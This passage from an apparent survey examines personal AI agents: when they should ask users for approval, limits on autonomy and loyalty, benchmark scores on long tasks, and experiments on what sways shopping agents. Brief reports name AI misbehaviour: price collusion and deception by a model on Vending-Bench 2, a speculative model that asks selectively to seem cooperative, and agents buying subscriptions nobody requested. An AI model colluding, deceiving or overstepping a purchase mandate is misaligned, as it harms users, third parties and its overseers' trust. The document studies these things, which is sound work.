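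Suppose the agent has found a non-refundable room in Denver for $300. There is a 2% chance that the user would object, perhaps because they have already arranged to stay with a cousin, in which case booking it would lose them the whole $300. An attentive user will always notice the problem on the approval screen. The interruption takes about $1 worth of the user's time and concentration. Asking saves 0.02 × $300 × 1 = $6 on average, which is more than $1, so the agent should ask.

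If the user approves most requests at a glance and notices only one problem in ten, the saving falls to $0.60, which is less than the approval step costs. With these numbers, the step saves money only if the user notices more than one problem in six.

It doesn't follow that the agent should book the room without asking. The expected loss is still $6, and the agent may have other ways to reduce it.

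| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Books without asking | 2% × $300 | $6.00 |
| Asks an attentive user | $1 interruption, no loss | $1.00 |
| Asks a user who notices one problem in ten | $1 + 90% of $6 | $6.40 |
| Books a refundable room for $4 more, without asking | $4 extra, no other loss | $4.00 |

For the inattentive user, the refundable room is the best choice, as long as they discover the problem in time to cancel. The agent could also leave the booking to the user. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) treats refusal as a separate option from executing the action or asking the user, which makes sense when the action is risky and asking the user is unlikely to reveal the problem.

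A user needs information as well as attention to notice an unwanted action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish the right to decide from the practical ability to get the outcome one wants. A user who approves a booking from the agent's summary has the right to refuse it but may lack the information to use that right well. If the agent chose the hotel for its transaction fee, even a careful user has almost no chance of noticing, so an approval step does little about divided loyalty.

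The agent also has to estimate the 2% chance of an objection itself. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. If the agent puts the chance at 0.2%, it will value a question to a fully attentive user at 60 cents and go ahead without asking. This is a serious weakness of the rule, because an agent that has misread its user may well be confident that it understood them correctly.

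Sometimes the agent can find the answer without the user. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search existing records, ask, or carry on with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is in the records and *a* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

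*p* × *a* × (1 − *a*)^*k* ÷ [1 − *p* + *p* × (1 − *a*)^*k*]

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user's mail contains the time of the rehearsal dinner, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there at all, so the next search's chance of success drops to 21%, then 14%, then 8%. At some point, asking the user becomes a better option than searching again.

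Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, since it can continue that work while it waits. In their model, several agents share one person's attention, so whether a question is worth asking depends on what else is waiting for that person. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating the agents cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. But their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it doesn't cover users who approve everything at a glance.

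The timing of approval also matters within a task. If an agent picks the wrong weekend at the start and asks the user only at the end, it has to rebook the flights and the hotel. Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, placed approval steps where they would save the most time, given how long users take to find a mistake, correct it and have the agent redo the work. In their study of 48 people, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. Their model minimises time, so it would need another term for irreversible mistakes.

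### Irreversible actions and harm to other people

When the user can undo an action, the only harm from the rule is the time and effort of undoing it. The user can delete a bad draft in seconds but can't unsend an email to the bride. Tomašev and colleagues want explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including all emails and purchases.

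A fixed requirement to ask is stricter than the cost-benefit rule. With a $4 pack of batteries and a 2% chance that the user will object, asking an attentive user saves 8 cents on average and costs $1. But a fixed requirement has the advantage of not depending on the agent's confidence in its own reading of the user. For small purchases, a spending limit seems a sensible compromise, because the user decides in advance how much to risk. A spending limit won't work for losses that have no obvious price, such as deleted family photographs or a medical letter sent to the wrong person.

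The rule has a more basic problem with harm to third parties, because it counts only the user's objections. Suppose the agent reserves tables at five Denver restaurants so that the family can choose on the night, then cancels four of them an hour before. The user is delighted, but the restaurants lose several hundred dollars. They never consented to that loss, and the user can't consent for them. Adding it to the harm in the formula hardly changes the result if the user would approve anyway, because the chance of an objection is still close to zero.

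Gabriel and colleagues address this more directly by describing alignment, the match between an AI system's behaviour and human values, as a relationship between the agent, the user, the developer and society. They list eight ways it can fail, including favouring the user at society's expense and favouring the developer at the user's. They think an assistant may reasonably be partial to its user but must also respect other people's rights, and they doubt that something like privacy should simply be weighed against the user's convenience. They argue that the balance between the parties should come from principles that people reach through fair public deliberation. This explains well why the user's approval isn't enough, but it gives an agent little guidance on a specific task such as booking a restaurant. In practice, someone would have to turn the principles into limits that the user can't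 switch off.

### Limits on autonomy and duties of loyalty

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users give up control. They describe five levels of AI system. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between set paths; at the third, it selects tools; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code beyond constraints that people have set. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

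They base this on a review of research and product marketing, considering values such as accuracy, privacy and safety one by one. Their argument is about where risks could arise, and they do not measure how often this happens. They accept that more autonomy can make agents more useful, and they report the opposing view that fully autonomous systems might help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. But they argue that even very advanced AI should remain under some human control.

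One of their examples is an agent connected to a bank account, which could easily buy things but could also drain the account. In early 2025 they wrote that companies had held back from agents that buy things autonomously because of this risk. Dots can now shop, but people still control the payment.

The paper's case against full autonomy is fairly strong, but it settles less about personal agents than the title suggests. An agent with only fixed tools for reading and sending mail is below the top level of autonomy but can still ruin a wedding. The levels measure how much of the program the model controls, which is only loosely related to how much harm the agent can do.

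Tomašev and colleagues would make the level of oversight depend on the task. An agent could do routine, reversible work with standing permissions, but would need closer supervision as the stakes or the uncertainty rise. They particularly worry about what management theorists call a zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that in current AI systems this zone covers almost any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. They want agents that can recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough that they should check before acting.

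For long chains of agents, the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the human. Since software can't pay compensation, a company would presumably have to accept that responsibility. The paper doesn't test its design, which relies on reputation systems and automated contracts that would need wide adoption. It also acknowledges that thorough checks may become too expensive for some users, and calls for a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

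Neither approach removes the provider's conflict of interest. Agency law addresses such conflicts in human agents through the duty of loyalty. According to Kolt, this duty forbids an agent to profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property and confidential information for other purposes. A transaction fee from a merchant looks much like the first of these, at least when the user hasn't agreed to it. But according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), no such duty currently applies to conversational AI, so an assistant could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge.

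*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains why training an agent to be helpful doesn't solve this. A helpful agent can find the user a good product but not the best deal, because the company that deployed it gave it secret instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law. It even treats a developer's own rules about harmlessness as a possible breach of loyalty if they deprive the user of a benefit. That goes too far if legality is the only limit, because an agent can legally serve its user at other people's expense in many ways, such as cancelling four restaurant tables.

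Researchers also disagree about what a loyal provider should do. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* would require it to disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it, or refuse the service. Disclosure is the easiest option and probably the weakest, because a notice that the provider earns commissions doesn't show which hotel the user missed. Kolt suggests a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. This rightly puts the burden on the agent, but the user would have to read the explanations. Even a perfectly loyal agent could still do something the user didn't want, such as book the one o'clock arrival.

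### The cost of asking too much

All these proposals take up the user's attention, and the main objection is that too many questions destroy the benefit of delegating. *SAFETY SENTRY* cites long-standing warnings from human-factors research that frequent confirmation prompts also lead people to trust the machine too readily and to stop reacting to alarms. Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern about approval requests.

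In terms of the asking rule, each extra question lowers the chance that the user notices a problem in the others. Suppose an agent makes ten bookings like the Denver room and asks about each, and the user notices nine problems in ten. Asking saves $5.40 per booking and costs $1, for a net gain of $44 across the ten bookings. Now suppose the agent also asks about 90 trivial steps, and the user starts clicking through and notices only one problem in ten. The questions about bookings then save $6 in total, while the 100 interruptions cost $100, leaving the user $94 worse off than if the agent had never asked.

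Developers therefore can't make an agent safe simply by training it to ask more questions. It may also learn to ask for the wrong reasons. Gabriel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave the language model Gopher ten arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown values that it was right to ask for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the more speculative concern that a sufficiently strategic system could appear cooperative by asking often about choices where it already agrees with the user and not asking about the rest.

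Hadfield and Koh regard the point at which an agent should defer to a human as a design choice whose economic effects are still an open question. Providers will make that choice with their own costs in mind as well as the user's. An approval step gives them a record that the user agreed, even if the user barely looked. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame.

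## Tests of whether agents finish multi-step tasks

The rule for when an agent should ask assumes that the agent can do the job once it knows what the user wants. Researchers test this with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that different models can attempt under similar conditions. They usually build copies of the apps and websites an agent would need, fill them with invented mail, orders and bank records, and give the agent an instruction. When the agent stops, a program checks what has changed in the copies.

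### Operating a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is probably the closest of the tests described here to a personal agent's work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent sees screenshots of a desktop computer and operates it with a mouse and keyboard. It can also use 31 websites hosted on the researchers' own servers, including an inbox, a bank and a team chat.

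In one task, the agent must file an expense claim. It reads a PDF guide to an old-fashioned claims site, finds the right amount among untidy receipts, matches orders in the mailbox to bank charges, and gets the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, an email arrives that changes the task. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user before submitting the claim. The "user" is another language model that answers only from a fixed set of facts.

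A program then compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. The partial score is the average credit across tasks, while the strict pass rate counts only tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint. The strict rate is more useful for an expense claim, because an employer may reject a claim that has the right receipts but the wrong account code. A nearly finished claim still saves the user some work, but only if they can tell which part is missing.

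The original OSWorld shows how quickly such tests become too easy. In 2024 the best model completed about 12% of its 369 tasks. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on a corrected version, according to R&D World (2026). But those tasks take a person about two minutes each. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.4% on them, completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

### Working through connected apps

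A personal agent often doesn't need a screen, because it can send commands directly to the apps its user has connected. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests this in a simulated company with 47 apps, including Slack and Google Workspace. The agent gets one instruction and must discover which commands exist, follow the company's policy documents and ignore planted distractions. For example, it might be told to follow up on yesterday's sales calls, which would mean updating the customer records, checking who may offer a discount and sending the right messages. The agent passes only if it has made every required change by the end.

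Toolathlon has 108 tasks covering office work, online selling, data analysis and web research. It gives the agent more than 600 tools across 32 apps. For example, the agent might have to mark homework that students have emailed in and enter the grades on a course website. Programs check the resulting files and what changed in the apps.

The table shows how scores changed during 2026. The June scores come from *OSWorld 2.0*. The November AutomationBench scores come from Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Both scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs, come from Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. The rest come from the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

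| Benchmark and measure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | Opus 4.8: 20.6% (June) | Fable 5.1: 41.7% (September) |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial | Opus 4.8: 54.8% (June) | Fable 5.1: 77.9% (September) |
| AutomationBench | Fable 5.1: 31.4% (September) | Gemini 4 Carbon: 53.9%; Fable 5.2: 51.4% (November) |
| Toolathlon Verified, one attempt | Opus 4.8: 79.9% | Fable 5.1: 77.8% (September) |
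| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.1: 17.9% | Fable 5.2: 41.3% (November) |

GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots at their launch, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Both are very likely partial scores, because they are close to Anthropic's partial scores and far above its strict ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements in those models, which followed in November.

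The rise is large, but some of the comparisons are inexact. OSWorld 2.0's creators corrected some of its tasks over the summer, and Anthropic warns against comparing its results directly with earlier ones. Anthropic's September scores for AutomationBench come from the benchmark's own leaderboard, which uses tasks that developers can't see, but the November table consists of Anthropic's own measurements, as Vonk points out. The harness also differs between tests. On OSWorld 2.0, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent type system commands as well as click, which it says the main official entries typically did not do.

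Independent testing also shows progress. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase, in which models work through large office projects with thousands of source files. Judges compare the results in pairs, and each model gets an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Fable 5.1 led in September with 1,694. Franzen reports that by November Opus 5.5 had 1,800 and Fable 5.2 had 1,785. These ratings only compare models with each other, so even the top model may leave a job unfinished. Fable 5.1, the leader in September, met 61.5% of the written requirements.

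Consumers may also get worse performance than the tests show. In June, one attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 task cost about $72 with Opus 4.8 at its highest setting and about $25 with GPT-5.5, while a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month. Prices have fallen since then, but a provider can hardly use that much computing on every task.

### Serving customers and running a shop

τ-bench (tau-bench), published in 2024 by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, tests an agent as a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. The agent has a policy document and tools for changing orders, and another language model plays the customer. The grader mainly compares the company's database at the end with the correct one. A personal agent would more often be the customer, but it must also follow written rules while someone presses for something else.

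In one task in the later τ²-bench, a customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline forbids such changes, so the agent is expected to refuse. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had instead upgraded the ticket to another cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flight. The grader marked this as a failure, although the customer got the new flight within the rules as written. Some failures on any benchmark are probably of this kind. Graders also sometimes accept wrong results. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that calls for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checked only the stops along the way would accept a driving route.

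Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, is one very long task. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers by email, haggling, restocking, setting prices and handling refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 in February 2026, against a previous best of $5,478, and lists price collusion and deception among the model's behaviours. The score doesn't measure how honestly an agent earned the money. More computing doesn't always raise the score. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 corrected the setting at which that model did best on Vending-Bench from maximum effort to high effort.

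### How small errors add up

Suppose every step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is then

*p*^*n*

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. OSWorld 2.0 tasks are far longer. Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task when it took one action at a time. At 99% per step, it would complete a task of that length about 4% of the time.

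It actually completed 13.9%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 99.4% per step. With the same number of steps per task, halving the error rate from about 0.6% to 0.3% per step would triple the share of completed tasks to 41.7%. This helps explain why scores on long tasks can jump within months.

The formula is too pessimistic about agents that check their work. An agent that takes the wrong order number from an inbox can still recover if it notices that the shop's page shows a different television. If it catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors in time, the chance that a step ends well becomes

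1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

| Success per step | Steps | Task success without repair | Task success if the agent repairs 4 errors in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 99% | 50 | 61% | 90% |
| 99% | 318 | 4% | 53% |

For long tasks, then, noticing mistakes can matter more than skill at any one step. The models that *OSWorld 2.0* examined in June seem to have been weak at this, spending less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. An agent that made few errors would also spend little effort on repair, but these agents left most tasks unfinished. They rarely had trouble clicking or typing. More often they forgot a requirement, missed a message that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked, or stopped without checking the result.

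The other doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on a benchmark of legal work by the company Harvey, in which the median task has 56 criteria. The model met 90.8% of the criteria but met every criterion in only 19.1% of tasks. If the errors were independent, the model would have met all 56 criteria of a median task less than 1% of the time. Even if every task had only 23 criteria, the fewest in the set, it would have met them all only about 11% of the time. The model's errors must therefore cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others.

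Agents fail more often on longer tasks, as the formula predicts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models compared finished any of the longest tasks. Long tasks may also be harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

### Succeeding every time

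Agents with the same average score can differ in how predictable they are. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts. The first always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, while the second has an 80% chance of completing each task. After a few weeks, the first agent's user knows which tasks to hand over, but the second agent's user still has to check everything.

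Repeated trials can distinguish an agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest from one that has an 80% chance of completing each task. If an agent has a chance *q* of completing a task, it will succeed at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, and every time with probability *q*^*k*. Researchers average these probabilities over all tasks and call the results pass@k and pass^k. With three attempts, both measures are 80% for the first agent. For the second, pass@3 is 99% and pass^3 is 51%.

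Pass@k suits tasks where someone can easily pick out the good attempt, such as writing code that can be checked with tests. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that pays bills, because the user can't have it pay the same bill several times and keep only the best attempt.

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues used pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts, to show how inconsistent the agents of 2024 were. GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

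Recent agents are much more consistent. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of the 108 Toolathlon tasks, and it succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. It completed 79 tasks (73.1%) all three times, nine once or twice, and 20 never. If it had had the same 77.8% chance on every task, it would have completed only 47% of them all three times. Fable 5.1 is therefore much more like the agent that can do a fixed set of tasks.

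This is fairly good news for users who delegate the same errand every week, since they can learn whether the agent handles it. It helps less with a one-off task such as a visa application. Retrying would also do little for the 20 tasks that failed every time. Some of these failures may be due to the test, because Anthropic left a few known defects in the checking programs, and safety filters ended four of the 324 attempts.

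A personal agent may have to repeat a task many more times than the three trials in the test. An agent with a 97% chance of paying a bill correctly each month would get through a year without a mistake only 69% of the time. Benchmarks also reset the situation before each trial, while in real use a mistake can affect later tasks. If the agent pays a bill twice in March, for example, it will find a different balance in April.

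### What the tests leave out

Benchmarks need tasks with a correct answer, which excludes much of what people ask of assistants. An instruction such as "keep it cheap" has no single correct result to check, because two travellers could reasonably want different flights. OSWorld 2.0 leaves out tasks that remained ambiguous after review. Only six of its 108 tasks test whether the agent will stop and ask the user, and on these Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. Simulated users also don't get bored, change their minds or approve things at a glance. In the tests of LongHorizon-Harness, the same language model acted as the agent, played the user and did the grading that needed judgment.

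The websites are also easier for agents to use than real ones. XLANG Lab hosted its own copies, partly to avoid changing layouts and real sites' blocks on automated visitors. This makes the test repeatable, but it removes obstacles that a shopping agent meets every day. OpenAI has shown GPT-6 Astra looking for a pediatrician and an apartment, and dealing with an appointment at the DMV, the American office for driving licences. It also reports that Astra with its updated software is 1.9 times as fast as the GPT-5.6 Sol version on Mind2Web, a benchmark of ordinary web errands. But OpenAI chose the demonstrations itself, and a faster agent does not necessarily finish more errands.

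None of these simulations involve real money. Strict scoring counts a forgotten attachment and a $900 payment to the wrong person as one failed task each, although most users would accept many forgotten attachments to avoid one such payment. An agent with a lower pass rate could therefore be better to trust with a bank card, if its failures are minor and easy to see. Some benchmarks have added separate checks for harmful side effects.

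Responsibility that lasts for weeks is the hardest thing for these tests to reproduce. Most tasks in OSWorld 2.0 would take no more than a morning, and the agent starts each one knowing that there is something to do. A personal agent watching a mailbox may go nine days without seeing anything important and then have to recognise the one message saying that a flight has been cancelled. Vending-Bench 2 comes closest, with a simulated year of decisions that affect later ones, but its agent has a single goal that never changes. A family's agent would have to notice that the school term has ended and stop ordering packed lunches.

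## Shopping experiments: what sways the agent and what sways its user

Most purchases have no single correct answer, so researchers study how agents shop by changing one detail of a listing, such as its place on the page, and counting how often the agent picks it. The argument that agents undercut advertising assumes that an agent reads every offer and ignores their order, and these experiments test that assumption. Other experiments study people who take advice from an assistant with a sponsor.

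### A mock shop with eight products

The shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent looks at a screenshot, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. It has no information about the buyer except that a typical person should like the product. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page. They shuffled the products, altered prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products a "Sponsored" tag, an "Overall Pick" tag (an endorsement from the platform) or a notice that only a few were left. The main results cover Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025.

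To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices among several options. It gives every product on a page a score:

score = position + tags + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + product effect + random error

Each position and each tag adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The logarithms (ln) make a 10% price rise count equally for a stapler and a washing machine. The product effect covers whatever stays the same about a listing, such as its brand. If *V* is the score without the random error, the chance that the agent picks product *j* is

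exp(*V*ⱼ) ÷ [exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + … + exp(*V*₈)]

Fitting the model means finding the amounts added to each product's score that best explain the agent's choices. Adding *x* to a product's score multiplies its odds of being picked by exp(*x*). For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" tag lowers the score by 0.248, which multiplies the odds by exp(−0.248), or 0.78. If the agent picks an untagged product 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tag reduces the odds to 0.087, which is a chance of 8.0%.

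The table shows what various changes do to a product that starts at 10%. The figures for price and position apply the published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
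| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Bottom row to top row, with "Sponsored" tag | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

All three models react to price about as strongly as human shoppers do, and all three are less likely to choose a product tagged "Sponsored". The tag lowers a product's chance of being chosen roughly as much as a price rise of 9% with Claude, 13% with Gemini or 17% with GPT-4.1. But a seller who buys a sponsored placement also gets a better position on the page. With Claude Sonnet 4, a paid move to the top row more than doubles the product's chance of being chosen, even with the tag. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tag cancels most of the benefit of the better position.

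The favoured position also varied by model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A platform that wanted to sell its best position would have to know which model each agent used. The bias persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so the page layout doesn't explain it. In that list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

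In another test, agents chose among products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest about 9% of the time. Older models did much worse. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest product in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. Discounts of 10% led to far fewer mistakes. Missing a 1% discount on a $30 lamp costs the buyer only 30 cents, so the mistakes matter more to sellers, who can't count on a small price cut to win a sale from an agent.

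The models made different choices even when the products were the same. Among fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. A real seller could lose customers overnight after such an update, even if no prices or listings had changed.

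Sellers can also adapt to the agents. The researchers picked one product per category, gave GPT-4.1 the page and every product's market share, and asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing features. They ran the same 200 trials before and after the rewrite. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three quarters of cases the rewrite had no statistically significant effect, but a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and a phone cover gained 23.6 with Gemini. Only one seller changed its description in these tests, and if all eight did, they could not all gain because market shares add up to 100%.

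### Later tests, and the price of a sentence

These models are now well over a year old, and the position effects in particular may be fading. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found these effects concentrated at low reasoning effort, where a model generates less reasoning text before it answers. Some models avoided products in the middle of the list, and higher effort reduced this penalty in each of those models. Wadi and Ma suggest that a listing's content may come to matter more than its position. But reasoning costs money, so a provider of free agents has a reason to run them at low effort, where position matters most.

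*PriceBench* (2026) checks whether a model reads the options at all before measuring its preferences. It shows the options in each of 3,600 booking tasks in both orders, so a model that judges them on their merits should pick the first one listed about half the time. Some models picked it at least 88.2% of the time, so the benchmark excludes them. Among the rest, more capable models chose more decisively, but capability didn't predict what they chose. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted how it would trade price against quality or treat a brand. Better models may therefore no longer be swayed by position but still disagree about which hotel is best.

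*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that a visible endorsement from the platform strongly sways agents. A platform's less visible preferences may have less influence. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. The models emphasised ratings and price, and seldom chose Amazon's default seller, because Amazon's method for picking the default heavily favours goods that it sells or ships itself.

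In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure the monetary value of a sentence in a product listing. They show an agent two closely matched products and add a sentence to one of them, such as a claim that experts recommend it. Then they raise that product's price until the agent picks it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's price equivalent. They ran 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, alternating which product came first and which carried the sentence.

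The table gives results for headphones as a percentage of the price. It covers three models that almost always chose the cheaper of two identical products when the prices differed by 10%. A price equivalent means little for models that barely react to price.

| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
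| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o would pay about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones if the listing claimed 10,000 customers. This may be reasonable, since a true claim of this kind is evidence of quality. Its response to the claim about returns is more clearly a mistake, because it would pay 22% more when the same fact was worded more positively.

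The method also shows why counting choices can mislead. When the prices were equal, GPT-4o picked the product that was running out of stock 95% of the time, but a price difference of less than 2% removed that preference. Being listed first was also worth little to these three models, at most 3.2% of the price. In the mock shop, by contrast, the top row was worth roughly a doubling of the price to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. A likely reason is that Buecheler and colleagues' products differed in almost nothing but price, while the mock shop's also differed in brand, rating and reviews, so price was only one of several differences that could affect the choice. The age of the models can't explain the gap, because GPT-4o is older than both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

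*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested agents with altered prices, ratings, orderings and nudges, and concluded that their choices are "easily bent by superficial cues". Buecheler and colleagues support the narrower claim that agents are susceptible to such cues, but that the effect depends on the sentence and the model. The recommendation by audio experts was worth almost 20% on headphones and only about 2% on a coffee machine, so GPT-4o did consider whether the experts were relevant. The study used only six pairs of products per category, and both categories are household electronics, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for hotels.

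### Advertisements on a newspaper's page

Agents may miss many of the advertisements on web pages. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a copy of the website of the Austrian newspaper *Tiroler Tageszeitung* and filled it with banners, videos, cookie notices and paywalls. They tested agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which work mainly from the page's underlying code. Each model attempted ten tasks, such as taking out a subscription or summarising the sports news, ten times each.

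In 120 attempts at subscription tasks, the agents clicked either an "Order Now" strip at the bottom of the screen or the "Subscribe" link at the top. They never clicked the side banners, which led to the same offer. These banners were linked images, and nothing in their code looked like a button. When the researchers laid a real button over both banners, the agents always chose the left one. The agents never scrolled down more than two screens. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from the image of the page, used only the link at the top.

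Nitu and colleagues turn this into advice for advertisers, such as adding buttons and hidden text labels. Following it would probably get more clicks from agents of this type, but the clicks they measured came from agents already instructed to subscribe. The strip saved those agents a step but didn't create demand for the newspaper, which is what most display advertising is meant to do.

A more worrying result came from a task in which the agent had to find competitions and enter the user in one. When entry required a purchase, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought a subscription in every trial, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 70%. The instruction included invented card details to use if needed, which an agent might reasonably take as permission to pay. Even so, few people who ask for a free chance at a prize want a newspaper subscription. The advertiser made a sale without persuading anyone,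 because the agent treated the purchase as a step in the task.

### When the seller is an agent too

In the mock shop, the listings stay as they are while the agent chooses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation developed mainly at Microsoft, gave the sellers agents as well. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents look for a meal or a building contractor among 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches, asks questions, receives offers and pays. The benefit to the customer is

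value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items, and the customer's gain is fit times value, minus the price paid. If a dish usually costs $11 and the customer requires live music, a restaurant that meets every requirement and charges $10 gives the customer a gain of $22 − $10 = $12. A restaurant without live music that charges $9 leaves the customer with a loss of $9.

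When the agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results reduced performance further. Going from three results to 100 cut total customer benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent can read hundreds of listings with little effort, as the theory of search cost assumes, but most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see.

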